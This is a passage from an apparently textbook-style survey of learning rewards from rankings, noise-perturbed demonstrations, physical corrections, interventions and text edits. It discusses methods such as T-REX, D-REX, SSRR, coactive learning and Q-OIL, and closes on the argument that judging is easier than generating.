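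Wrong labels also did more damage than the Hopper experiment suggests. In one test, simulated judges mislabeled fewer than 3 percent of pairs, and adding more of their comparisons seemed to make the policy worse. The aim of the task may explain the difference. Hopper only has to move forward without falling, while scratching an itch requires the right place, the right force and a repeated motion. Tien and colleagues also tested HalfCheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With enough comparisons, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one, in line with the T-REX results. T-REX's success with these robots is therefore weak evidence that it would work on tasks with more complicated aims.

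### Repairing a misleading reward

People can sometimes supply the missing information directly. When Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had made a proper scratching motion, performance improved greatly, even though the network could in principle have computed this from the other features. Adding a penalty for straying from the training data, which also seemed a natural remedy, made performance worse in their test.

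Engineers can also ask for new comparisons once the policy starts to exploit the reward. A person shown a spinning arm and one that reaches the target will pick the second, and training on that choice lowers the network's reward for spinning. This gives up one of T-REX's main advantages, that people can finish judging before training begins.

Another approach is to keep many rewards that fit the ranking instead of choosing one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) does this with a method called Bayesian REX. It trains a network to describe each state by 64 features, then samples many sets of weights for those features, favoring weights that make the ranking probable. Sampling 100,000 rewards from 66 comparisons took about five minutes on a laptop. With the same 12 demonstrations per game as T-REX, the method beat the best demonstration in all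 five Atari games tested and did better than T-REX in three.

In the cup example, suppose the program keeps both (1, −1) and (0, −1) and gives them equal weight. The average reward has weights of (0.5, −1), so the unseen path scores 4.5 and standing still scores 0, which gives the robot a reason to move. But averaging helps only if some of the rewards are roughly right. It would not have prevented the feeding failure if every sampled reward had favored moving the spoon past the head.

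Engineers can also use the sampled rewards to see how uncertain a policy's return is. They calculate the return under every sampled reward and look at a low percentile, such as the fifth, to estimate how badly the policy might do. When the sampled rewards rank two behaviors differently, engineers can ask a person which is better. For example, the two sets of weights for the cup rank standing still and the middle attempt differently, and someone who watches both can quickly tell which is better.

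## Ranking demonstrations without a human judge

T-REX needs someone to rank the demonstrations, which takes time and can be done badly, as the Mechanical Turk workers' labels for Enduro showed. Old recordings usually come without a ranking, and attempts of similar quality are hard to put in order. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rank demonstrations automatically. The best-known method relies on a program's ability to make a clumsy policy worse, which is easy even when the program cannot improve it.

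### Making a clone worse on purpose

Brown and colleagues introduced their method, D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation), in the same paper as the theorem on when a policy trained on a learned reward can outperform the demonstrator.

1. Behavioral cloning trains a policy on unranked demonstrations.
2. The program runs this clone many times at several noise levels. At noise level ε, the clone takes a random action with probability ε and its usual action otherwise.
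3. The program labels each run as better than every run with more noise.
4. T-REX learns a reward from these labels.
5. Reinforcement learning trains a new policy on the learned reward.

The labels are right if the clone does better than random behavior and if more noise makes it do worse. A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose a run has T steps, each with one right action and a great many wrong ones, and the clone picks the right one with probability q. Then

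expected wrong actions ≈ T × [1 − q(1 − ε)]

If T is 100 and q is 0.8, the clone makes 20 mistakes without noise, 60 at a noise level of 0.5 and 100 at a noise level of 1. A reward that subtracts a point per mistake fits these runs and scores a run with no mistakes highest, though the demonstrator never managed one. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad and ignores that one mistake can lead to another. But when Brown and colleagues added noise to clones on nine tasks, average performance fell almost steadily as the noise increased.

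The noise also affects which features the reward depends on. A feature that is common in clean runs and rare in noisy ones tends to get a positive weight. A feature that is equally common at every noise level is not evidence of quality, so the program can ignore it.

### How D-REX performed

Brown and colleagues used one demonstration for each simulated robot and ten for each Atari game, all from partly trained reinforcement-learning programs. They used these demonstrations to generate 100 noisy runs per task. They compared D-REX with behavioral cloning and with GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behavior from the demonstrator's. For the games, they also trained a policy that earned one point for every step it survived.

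| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | Cloning | GAIL | One point per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,168 | 2,072 | 944 | 2,700 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 188 | 973 | −116 | 85 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,269 | 1,778 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 30 | 0.3 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 83 | 62 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | 8.6 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 1,014 | 738 | 17,074 |
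| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 530 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 427 | 365 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks, and beat both imitation methods on all but Hopper and Pong. As with T-REX, the figures come from the best of three training runs, and the Q\*bert score comes from a known loophole in the game.

The last column shows that an agent trained without demonstrations, on a reward of one point per step, beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so much of D-REX's advantage in those games may come from staying alive. Staying alive can't explain its advantage in Enduro or Seaquest, where a player can make the game last by doing nothing.

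D-REX also needed some human help. On many games, the policy sometimes sat at the start screen, collecting a small reward for each moment it stayed. Brown and colleagues fixed this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them below everything else. The fix relied on their knowledge that doing nothing is a bad way to play these games, though they acknowledge that doing nothing might be the best choice in a very risky situation.

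### Measuring how much worse the noise makes it

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels. Take three runs with increasing noise and total rewards r₁, r₂ and r₃. If r₁ and r₃ are fixed, the ranking loss is lowest when

r₂ = (r₁ + r₃) / 2

The middle run gets the same reward whether it had 1 percent noise or 50 percent. The proof lets each run's total reward take any value, whereas D-REX's network scores individual states. A run with 1 percent noise visits almost the same states as a clean one, so the network probably could not give the two runs such different totals. Still, the labels don't include how much worse each amount of noise makes a run.

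To measure that damage, Chen and colleagues added noise to well-trained policies on ten tasks. Performance fell along an S-shaped curve:

performance(ε) = c / [1 + exp(−k(ε − x₀))] + y₀

The parameters c, k, x₀ and y₀ set the curve's height, steepness, midpoint and vertical position. When they were fitted to each task and policy, the curve explained 99.6 percent of the variation in performance on average, compared with 81.2 percent under D-REX's assumption.

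On a new task nobody knows the true performance, so their method, SSRR, has to estimate the curve. It first uses a form of IRL to infer a policy and a rough reward from the demonstrations. It runs the policy at many noise levels, scores the runs with the rough reward, and fits the curve to the scores. Then it trains a second reward to minimize the average of

[total reward of a run − performance(ε)]²

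The curve smooths out errors in the rough reward. But the rough reward is unreliable in states its own policy rarely visits, so Chen and colleagues also add noise while training that reward.

| Robot | Correlation with true reward: D-REX | SSRR | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | SSRR policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.85 | 0.94 | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | −0.02 | 0.94 | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
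| Ant | 0.62 | 0.97 | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

The curve accounts for only part of the improvement. When D-REX learned from the same noisy runs as SSRR, its correlation on Hopper rose to 0.88, so most of the improvement there came from better runs. On Ant, its correlation fell to 0.20, so the curve mattered a great deal there. For both methods, the researchers trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards most closely matched the true one, which engineers could not do on a new task.

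The researchers also tested SSRR on a real robot arm that played table tennis. They guided the arm by hand through five weak topspin strokes. After training, the robot succeeded on 75 percent of its strokes, and its successful returns were 32 percent faster on average than the demonstrations.

### When noise is a poor measure of quality

A random action does little harm while a robot is standing idle and a lot of harm in the middle of a maneuver. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021) point out in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* that two runs with the same noise can therefore differ greatly in quality. Adding noise also fails to produce some kinds of bad behavior. A simulated cheetah that moves at random stays roughly where it is, which is better than running backward. If the demonstrator had run backward, adding noise would have improved the clone,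 and every label would have been reversed.

They tried other ways to make policies worse, such as training on fewer demonstrations or penalizing large weights in the policy's network. With the weight penalty, the final HalfCheetah policy scored 8,022, compared with 2,853 for SSRR. On Ant, the final policies from every alternative scored below the average demonstration. A larger penalty did not reliably produce a worse policy, since one policy acted randomly at a penalty of 10 but performed well at 100.

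The timing of noise can matter too. *PROF* (2025) uses noisy copies of expert demonstrations to choose between reward functions, but it leaves the last step of each copy unchanged. A random action there could turn a success into a failure, or the reverse.

### Long games against an opponent

*SPLASH!* applies noise-based ranking to capture-the-flag, in which two teams of boats try to grab each other's flag and bring it home. D-REX learns from short clips, which works for running because every clip shows similar motion. In capture-the-flag, one clip may show a boat guarding its flag and another may show a boat attacking, and neither is better in general.

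D-REX also keeps T-REX's rule that the clip from the better run never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one, which favors rewards that rise over time. The rule can produce wrong labels when a team falls behind during a game. If a team loses two games, D-REX may label the end of the less noisy game as better than the start of the noisier one, even though the team was level at the start and behind at the end.

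The SPLASH method compares whole games, sampled at intervals. It drops any pair in which the less noisy game had the lower score, and it trains the reward to end above its starting level in games the team wins and below it in games the team loses. Demonstrators choose maneuvers such as "attack" or "guard" instead of steering. This made cloning much easier. A clone of the chosen maneuvers won 99 of 100 games against a programmed opponent, compared with 2 for a clone of the steering commands.

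In a sample game, the learned reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents captured one. D-REX's reward was too erratic to show either clearly. But the paper reports no policy trained on the learned reward. The clone won those 99 games, and it also played the three games with real boats on the Charles River, winning one, losing one and tying one. The experiments support the claim that the reward tracks the score, but not the claim that optimizing it would beat the demonstrators. The method also needs an engineer to define the score, which is a large part of what a judge would have provided.

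### Later attempts and second tries

If demonstrators improve with practice, the order of their attempts can serve as the ranking. One T-REX experiment tested this by taking demonstrations from a reinforcement-learning program and ranking them by their order in its training instead of by score. T-REX could still learn useful rewards, because it tolerates some wrong labels.

Comparing only attempts that are far apart in the sequence makes the labels much more accurate. Suppose someone improves by 1 point per attempt on average, and each score also varies randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points. An attempt is then worse than the one before it 41 percent of the time, but worse than the one ten attempts earlier less than 1 percent of the time. With simulated robots, D-REX similarly ignores pairs whose noise levels differ by less than 0.3.

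People get better with practice, but they also get tired and find easier ways to do things. Someone might try the smooth lift (path A) a few times, find it exhausting and settle on the detour (path B). Ranking later demonstrations higher would put B above A.

A single recording can also contain a ranking. When a robot's operator grasps a block badly, lets go and tries again, the moments before the mistake and after the recovery are both better than the moment in between. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026) train a model on these comparisons in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*. Elsewhere in a successful recording, the model learns to predict how much of it has gone by. Behavioral cloning then gives more weight to stretches where the model's score rises and less to those where it falls.

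They tested the method on four tasks with a real robot arm, such as folding a towel and opening a drawer. Ordinary cloning succeeded in 41 percent of trials. Cloning weighted by a model of progress alone succeeded in 63 percent, and adding the comparisons around retries raised this to 80 percent. On separate recordings, the full method gave bad actions an average weight of 0.11, compared with 0.54 for the progress model and 1 for ordinary cloning.

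People still have to mark the start of each correction and label each recording as a success or a failure, but the demonstrator has already made the most useful judgment by deciding to try again. Qin and colleagues note that some retries are exploratory and some corrections fail, and in those cases the assumption of a drop and recovery is wrong. Demonstrators also retry only what they think is worth fixing. A person who is content with path B never goes back to try path A, and the model treats each step along B as progress.

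### When everyone takes the same shortcut

Suppose every demonstration shows path B because path A is too tiring. The robot chooses its path in a single decision, so a random action picks A, B or C with equal probability. The true task rewards are 10 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C.

| Noise level | Path A | Path B | Path C | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 7.00 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 67% | 17% | 6.83 |
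| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.67 |

D-REX's assumption holds here, since more noise lowers the average reward, but the learned reward is still wrong. Path B becomes rarer as noise increases, so it gets the highest learned reward. Paths A and C become more common at the same rate, so they get equally low learned rewards, although A is the best path and C the worst. Reinforcement learning on this learned reward produces path B.

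More demonstrations of path B would not help. SSRR's curve would not help either, because it relies on a rough reward derived from the same demonstrations. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) describes other automatic methods, including one that selects demonstrations by how consistent they are, but that method could favor a detour if people always take the same one.

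A person who watched the noisy runs could correct the labels by ranking the runs that took path A above those that took path B. But in a real task, noise would hardly ever produce path A. If the smooth lift takes 50 particular actions in a row, with four options each time, random actions will produce it less than once in 10³⁰ attempts. Someone has to find another way to generate it, such as adding a motor that makes the stick less tiring to use.

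Ranking runs by noise can sometimes correct a fault that every demonstration shares. The HalfCheetah demonstration was slow, but noise made the clone even slower, so the learned reward favored speed, and the final policy scored five times as much as the demonstration. The outcome depends on whether noise makes the fault worse or rarer. Noise adds to the slips of an unsteady hand, so the learned reward penalizes slips. But noise also disrupts a habitual detour, so the reward favors keeping the detour. Similarly, when a person wrongly expects the stick to respond late and keeps pushing the cup past the coaster, a random gentle push might land the cup on it, but the run would be ranked lower for that noise. To correct shared habits, whether they come from false beliefs or from saving effort, a program needs a person to compare the usual behavior with something better.

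## Corrections and edits as an easier way to teach

A person can't compare a habit with something better until someone produces the better version. A *correction* is a person's change to a machine's behavior while it acts, or to its output afterwards. The machine makes the first attempt, so the person only has to improve part of it.

Correcting a robot's attempt should take less skill than demonstrating the whole task. Suppose that carrying a cup takes 20 movements and a person gets each one right 95 percent of the time. They get all 20 right in about 0.95²⁰ = 36 percent of their demonstrations. If the robot already makes 18 of the movements well, the person has to fix only two, and gets both right about 0.95² = 90 percent of the time. They also have to notice which two need fixing, but people are often better at judging movements than at making them.

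Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, describe demonstrations and corrections as complementary, because a demonstration outlines the whole task while a correction adjusts a short stretch of the robot's motion. Pushing the arm by hand also avoids the restricted controls of a joystick. People who edit text have a further advantage because they can change any word in any order, whereas someone correcting a moving robot has to start from wherever the robot is.

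### A guarantee for small improvements

*Coactive learning* is a mathematical model of a machine that learns from its user's improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, proposed it for systems such as search engines and translation programs. Each round has three steps:

1. The machine receives a request x, such as a search query, and shows the output y that scores highest under its current weights w.
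2. The user returns an output ȳ that they like somewhat better. It does not have to be the best possible output, y*.
3. The machine changes its weights to w + φ(x, ȳ) − φ(x, y), where φ lists the features of an output.

The update raises the weight of any feature that the user's version has more of. The user's *utility* U, which plays the part of task reward, is also a weighted sum of the features, with weights w* that the machine does not know. Feedback is *α-informative* if it closes at least a fraction α of the gap between the machine's output and the best one:

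U(ȳ) − U(y) ≥ α × [U(y*) − U(y)]

For example, suppose the robot drags the cup along path C, which has a task reward of 3, and the person corrects it to the detour, path B, which has a reward of 7. The best path has a reward of 10, so the correction closes 4 points of a 7-point gap, and α is 4/7, or about 0.57.

The machine's *regret* in a round is the gap U(y*) − U(y). Shivaswamy and Joachims prove that its average over T rounds is at most

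2R‖w*‖ / (α√T)

where R is the greatest possible length of a feature vector and ‖w*‖ is the length of the user's weights. The proof goes as follows:

- The machine shows the output with the highest score under w, so the user's version never scores higher under those weights. This limits how fast w can grow, and after T rounds its length is at most 2R√T.
- Each update adds the user's improvement in utility to the product w* · w, so after T rounds this product equals the total improvement.
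- The product of two vectors cannot exceed the product of their lengths, so the total improvement is at most 2R√T × ‖w*‖.
- The regret in each round is at most 1/α times the improvement. Dividing the limit on total improvement by αT gives the result.

If the machine kept producing equally bad outputs, the user's improvements would add up in proportion to T and eventually exceed a limit that grows only with √T.

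Learning can still be slow when the user's improvements are small. If R and ‖w*‖ are both 1, utilities lie between −1 and 1. If the user always returns the best output, average regret is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds, but with an α of 0.1 the same guarantee takes 10,000 rounds. If the feedback misses the α condition by ξ in some rounds, the bound grows by the average ξ over all rounds, divided by α.

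The model suits people of limited skill because it assumes they search only the outputs they can reach. Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving*, extended it to experts who can make only small, local improvements, and measured how much effort learning required from the experts. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) fits coactive learning into a general method for correcting robots, with the same worst-case rate.

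Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real feedback improves on the machine's output, using records of 16 students who each used Google to answer ten questions. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, then used five people's relevance ratings to compare the new list with the original. The new list was better for about 60 percent of queries and worse for about 10 percent. For most of the rest, the list stayed the same because the student had clicked only the top result or nothing. The clicks remained reliable for students who had unknowingly received Google's top ten results in reverse order. However, clicking takes almost no skill, so the study does not show that people can improve a robot's motion as reliably.

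### Learning from a push on a robot arm

Robots traditionally treated a push as a disturbance and went back to what they were doing. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treat it as evidence about the objective the robot should have. To use this evidence, a program first has to turn the push into a path. Li, Canberk and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*, do this by bending the robot's planned path in the direction of the force. They describe the usual model of a single push, in which the probability of the bent path is proportional to

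exp(R(bent path) − γ × ‖bent path − planned path‖²)

The second term represents effort, since a larger change takes more pushing. If the reward R is a weighted sum of features Φ with weights θ, and the program treats the planned path as the main alternative, the log-likelihood is roughly

θ · [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)] − effort

It rises fastest when each weight changes in proportion to the change in its feature, which gives the update

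θ ← θ + step size × [Φ(bent path) − Φ(planned path)]

This is the coactive learning update with an adjustable step size.

Suppose the robot is about to carry the cup over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The push moves the cup 10 centimeters farther from the laptop, but also 8 centimeters closer to a vase, and makes the path 3 centimeters longer. With a step size of 0.1, the weight on distance from the laptop rises by 1, the weight on distance from the vase falls by 0.8 and the weight on path length rises by 0.3. The robot now keeps away from laptops, but has also learned to approach vases and take long routes.

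*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) cites two responses to this problem. In later work, Bajcsy's group updated only the feature that changed most, which reduced unintended learning. Bobu and colleagues had the robot check how well the features it knows explain a push, in case the person cares about something else.

A person may also need several pushes to fix one mistake. Li and colleagues give the example of two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries. To steer the bag past a hat, the person pushes the nearer arm away, which moves the arms closer together and squeezes the bag. The person then has to pull the other arm outward. A program that considers each push separately wrongly learns from the first one that the person wants to squeeze the bag.

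Li and colleagues therefore score the whole sequence of K pushes:

D = Σ d^(K − t) × R(path after push t) − γ × Σ (force of push t)²

The number d, between 0 and 1, gives earlier paths less weight. To judge a candidate reward, the program compares D with the highest value the person could have achieved under that reward:

likelihood = exp(D − highest possible D)

In an invented example, d is 0.5 and each push takes 0.5 points of effort. The bag's clearance from the hat is 3 after both pushes. The squeezing is 2 after the first push and 0 after the second.

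| Candidate reward | After push 1 | After push 2 | D | Highest possible D | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance minus squeezing | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Clearance plus squeezing | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | 7 | 0.08 |

A person who liked squeezing would have stopped after the first push, keeping the 5 points and saving the effort of the second. The program can therefore rule out that the person liked squeezing, as long as someone who can move only one arm at a time could not have protected the bag better.

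Finding the highest possible D is slow, so the program computes it in advance for a sample of candidate rewards. It picks random times for the pushes and optimizes their forces. In experiments online and with real robots, people conveyed their aims better with this method than when the program treated each push separately or used only the final path.

### The moment a person steps in

The timing of a correction can also help a program infer what the person wants. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses recordings of 120 people supervising a robot arm as it put shapes into matching holes, with 3,585 corrections in total. Each person watched 64 attempts and could grab the arm at any time. The researchers told them the robot was learning from their corrections, but it was following prepared paths, some of which led to the wrong place.

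For each possible goal, the program estimated how likely a person was to step in at that moment and how well their first movement pointed toward the goal. It located the goal better with both estimates than with either alone, as long as the correction came in the first 90 percent of the planned path. When later corrections were included, it did worse with both than with the movement alone. On this task, timing could help a robot respond sooner, but it added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because most people released it very close to the goal.

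People also step in for different reasons. In an earlier analysis of the same study, people intervened sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when the robot seemed more competent. A program that treats an early correction as a sign of a serious mistake could therefore be wrong.

In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn 876 of these corrections into two sets of comparisons. One set ranks the corrected motion above the planned motion it replaced. The other ranks each moment leading up to the correction above the next one, on the assumption that the person's opinion of the robot was falling until they stepped in. A network learns from these comparisons to score moments, much as T-REX learns from a ranking.

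Comparisons with the replaced motion worked best for inferring the goal. Comparisons from before the correction worked best for predicting when someone would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in one set of tests. The scores worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the network's training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used the scores to train a robot. But their comparisons have an advantage over treating a correction as a demonstration, because they require only that the correction improved on the plan. As Wang and Fitzgerald point out, a corrected path may be an acceptable recovery rather than what the person ideally wants.

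### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues deal with ambiguous pushes by letting people change the robot's surroundings. The robot repeats the same motion while the person moves virtual objects until the motion is acceptable to them. If the person moves the laptop out of the way but leaves the vase, neither path length nor arm posture can explain the change. Moving a virtual laptop probably also takes less skill than steering an arm around it.

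They tested this on a scene with a laptop that the robot had to avoid and a cup that it could ignore, placed side by side. The training data were *traces*, sequences that lead from a bad arrangement to a good one. When the traces moved the arm, all four models they tried assigned a high cost to the area where the laptop and the cup had originally stood, and none learned that the laptop was the problem. When the traces moved the laptop, a model that received the arm's position relative to each object learned nearly the right cost. Two others avoided too large an area, and the fourth, an older method, did not connect the cost with the laptop.

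The researchers made the traces themselves, so the experiment shows that changes to a scene can contain the missing information, but not that ordinary users would provide it. People would still have to push the arm to express a preference about its speed or posture.

### Interventions that were worse than demonstrations

All these methods assume that a correction is usually an improvement. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that this was often false. Eight people familiar with operating robots by remote control supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, for 24 runs in total. They took over with a hand controller when they thought the robot was failing or making too little progress.

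To evaluate what people did, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used it to estimate the number of steps left to the goal. The score for an action is

suboptimality = steps left after this action / steps left after the best action

A score of 1 is ideal, and a score of 2 means the action doubles the remaining time. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and interventions averaged 3.16. In 83.0 percent of interventions, the robot approached the goal more slowly than the reference policy would have, and in 30.1 percent it ended up farther from it. The person's action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 percent of corrections.

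One likely reason is that people react to a stall rather than to a single bad action. The estimated value of the robot's next action was about the same whether or not people stepped in, but when they did, the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. Its next action could therefore be reasonable and hard to improve on. Stalled robots are probably also in awkward positions that a demonstrator would have avoided from the start.

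People also cannot see the robot's plan, so they may steer it to the right when it is about to grasp an object from the left. Either grasp could work, but switching between them takes time. Teegavarapu and colleagues favor this explanation for why people's actions differ from those of the fully trained policies, because people and policies both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time.

The comparison with demonstrations may exaggerate the difference in skill. Because the score is a ratio, two wasted steps raise it to 2 when the goal is two steps away but only to 1.04 when it is 50 steps away. If people often intervened near the goal, they would get worse scores for the same mistakes. The score also counts only time, so people who move slowly to be careful get worse scores. Neither point explains why almost a third of interventions moved the robot away from the goal. However, the study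 tested only eight people in simulation, so we can't tell from it how common this is elsewhere.

A robot that copied these interventions would learn their faults. Q-OIL, the researchers' method, uses the interventions as hints about what to try. The robot learns by reinforcement learning, with a small bonus for every action a person takes during an intervention. The bonus encourages the robot to explore similar actions, but the robot also learns from the task's own reward and can still find better ones. As people intervene less, actions with a bonus make up less of the training data.

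The bonus could easily backfire. Reinforcement learning often uses a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action, and a critic passes value back from each state to the actions that led there. With a bonus of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the blunder that made a person step in would gain 0.45 in estimated value, so the robot might learn to repeat it. Q-OIL therefore trains two critics toward different targets:

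task critic: task reward + γ × task critic's value of the next state

optimistic critic: task reward + bonus + γ × task critic's value of the next state

The policy mainly follows the optimistic critic, with a slight bias toward copying the person's actions. The bonus raises the estimated value of the correction but not of the blunder before it, because both critics take the value of the next state from the task critic.

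Four people then supervised simulated robots on two tasks, using six methods. Q-OIL learned more successfully than the existing methods and needed fewer interventions. A real two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50 percent of 30 trials, but never succeeded when trained with the same method without the bonus. It poured coffee beans from a test tube in 70 percent of ten trials with the bonus, compared with 30 percent without it.

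In simulations where a perfect expert made the corrections, methods that copied the corrections were competitive. Engineers therefore need to know the quality of people's corrections before choosing a learning method.

### Marking errors or rewriting them

Text stays still while someone edits it, so the editor doesn't have to take over in mid-movement, but rewriting a sentence still takes more work than pointing out what is wrong with it. In *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) compared the two methods on machine translations of TED talks from English into German. Ten participants, most of them students of translation or interpreting, each corrected 100 sentences, marked the wrong words in another 100, and chose between the two methods for 100 more.

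Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. On average, correcting took 42 more seconds and 42 more clicks and keystrokes. When participants could choose, they marked 61.9 percent of the sentences, although 60 percent of participants said afterward that they generally preferred correcting. Some wanted to insert a missing word or change the word order, which marking did not allow.

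A marked sentence shows the translation program which words are wrong but not what should replace them. Kreutzer and colleagues trained the program to maximize

Σ δ × log P(word | English sentence, earlier German words)

with a δ of 0.5 for unmarked words and −0.5 for marked ones. This makes the unmarked words more likely and the marked words less likely. For corrected sentences, they used ordinary supervised learning on the new text. The table shows BLEU scores, which measure how closely translations overlap with a professional one.

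| Training data | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (original program) | 23.9 |
| All corrections | 24.6 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 |
| Markings | 24.6 |
| Random markings | 24.1 |

Markings therefore improved the program as much as corrections did on this measure, in about a fifth of the time. When the researchers used only as many corrections as people could make in the time spent marking, most of the gain from corrections disappeared. The paper concludes that marking takes "several orders of magnitude" less effort, which is far more than these figures support. Marking became more efficient than correcting after about five and a half hours of total work.

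Human raters preferred 49.1 percent of the translations from the program trained on corrections to the original program's, compared with 43.0 percent for the program trained on markings. Each program learned from only about a thousand sentences, so the results could differ with more data.

The researchers also reduced each correction to one number for the whole sentence, based on the share of words the participant had changed. Training on these numbers gave the same scores as training on the full corrections. In this experiment, the program seems to have benefited mainly from the judgment in each correction, and the replacement words added nothing measurable.

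Markings were less consistent than corrections, however. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, participants' agreement was 0.20 when marking and 0.54 when correcting. The scale compared only how much of each sentence they marked or changed, not whether they chose the same words. A program may need several people's markings to identify bad sentences reliably.

### Learning from edited answers

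Engineers can use an edited chatbot answer as a demonstration or as half of a comparison. If a person chooses the better of two answers and then edits it, they produce a ranking:

edited > chosen > rejected

Adding an edited answer gives a reward model three comparisons, and the edited answer, which may be better than anything the chatbot wrote, appears in two of them. Editing also takes less work than writing a full answer, so paid writers have less reason to do careless work.

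The edited answer differs from the chosen answer in only a few places, which makes it easier to tell what the person cared about. But if people usually edit by adding something, the reward model could learn that longer answers are better, just as the feeding robot learned to reward movement toward the back of the head.

Some preferences show up across many edits, as when a user keeps shortening emails. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao et al., 2024) introduces PRELUDE, a framework for inferring the preferences behind a user's edits and using them to write the next draft. Its algorithm, CIPHER, outperformed the alternatives on two writing tasks. CIPHER does not require changing the language model, which is useful when a user cannot train it.

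The user in those tests was GPT-4, and the researchers leave tests with people for future work. A simulated user doesn't get tired of typing, so its edits may reveal preferences that a busy person would not bother to express.

### What people leave unchanged

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to a starting point. An editor starts from the machine's draft and often keeps whatever is tolerable. In the effort model, a person who notices a fault fixes it only if

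R(after) − R(before) > λ × C(change)

Suppose a clumsy sentence lowers an answer's task reward by 2 points, and rewriting it would cost the editor 3 points of effort. The sentence stays. A program that treats the edited answer as ideal will learn to write such sentences, while one that treats it only as better than the draft will not draw that conclusion. The edit shows a lower bound on what the person wants:

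R(ideal answer) ≥ R(edited answer) > R(draft)

Editors also miss some of the machine's errors. In the translation study, one English sentence mentioned software called "cadnano", which the program changed to "Caboano". The editor left the error in, even though the correct name was on the screen. Kreutzer and colleagues call this the "telephone game" effect, in which mistakes that sound fluent survive because editors attend to more obvious ones. Someone translating from scratch would probably have copied the name correctly. Edited text can therefore contain the machine's errors, unlike a demonstration, where any errors are the person's own.

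Sometimes people change too much. Participants left only 0.29 percent of sentences untouched when correcting translations, compared with 26.20 percent when marking them. They changed more than twice as many words as they marked, and some of the sentences they rewrote were already adequate and fluent. Asking people to correct something may make them feel they ought to change it. In such cases, the edited version may be no better than the draft, so even the lower bound is unreliable.

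Anchoring also weakens the guarantee from coactive learning. Once the robot takes path B, a person who finds the detour tolerable stops correcting it. Their improvement is 0, although B is still 3 points below the best path, so the feedback falls short of the α condition by 3α in every round. Dividing this shortfall by α adds 3 points to the bound on average regret, which means the guarantee holds even if the robot takes the detour forever.

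Some methods make a stronger assumption, which anchoring can violate. Mehta and Losey train a reward model to score a person's input above slightly altered versions of it. This makes sense if people keep adjusting until they are satisfied. If they stop early because pushing the arm is tiring, some of the altered versions are better than the input, and the reward model learns to score them too low.

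Showing people different drafts of a robot's path can help, because they can accept a better path without having to produce it. But a person who leaves two drafts unchanged has not indicated which they prefer.

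## Why training on judgments can beat training on demonstrations

Someone who wouldn't bother to edit either of two drafts may still say which is better. When judging work is easier than producing it, such choices can teach a machine things that demonstrations can't. Some prominent researchers think judging is nearly always easier. Leike (2022), in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, calls this "a very general principle that holds across many domains". Christiano has argued that checking is much easier than generating in almost every field of research and development.

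Many of Leike's examples come from everyday life. Sports fans can tell who is ahead in a match they could never play in. Shoppers can compare smartphones without being able to build one. Employers spend far less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working. Leike also gives exceptions where judging is harder. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is genuine, and buyers of nutritional supplements can't check the contents without a laboratory.

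His most detailed example is NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and that four reviews take 12 hours altogether. Even so, separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds. If two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would agree on

0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5 percent

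of them. Two committees can also agree because they share a prejudice. The example shows that reviewing is much faster than writing, but it is weaker evidence that reviewers are right.

### Facts, computations and matters of taste

The taxonomy that Davidson and colleagues proposed in May 2026 separates three forms of the generation–verification gap.

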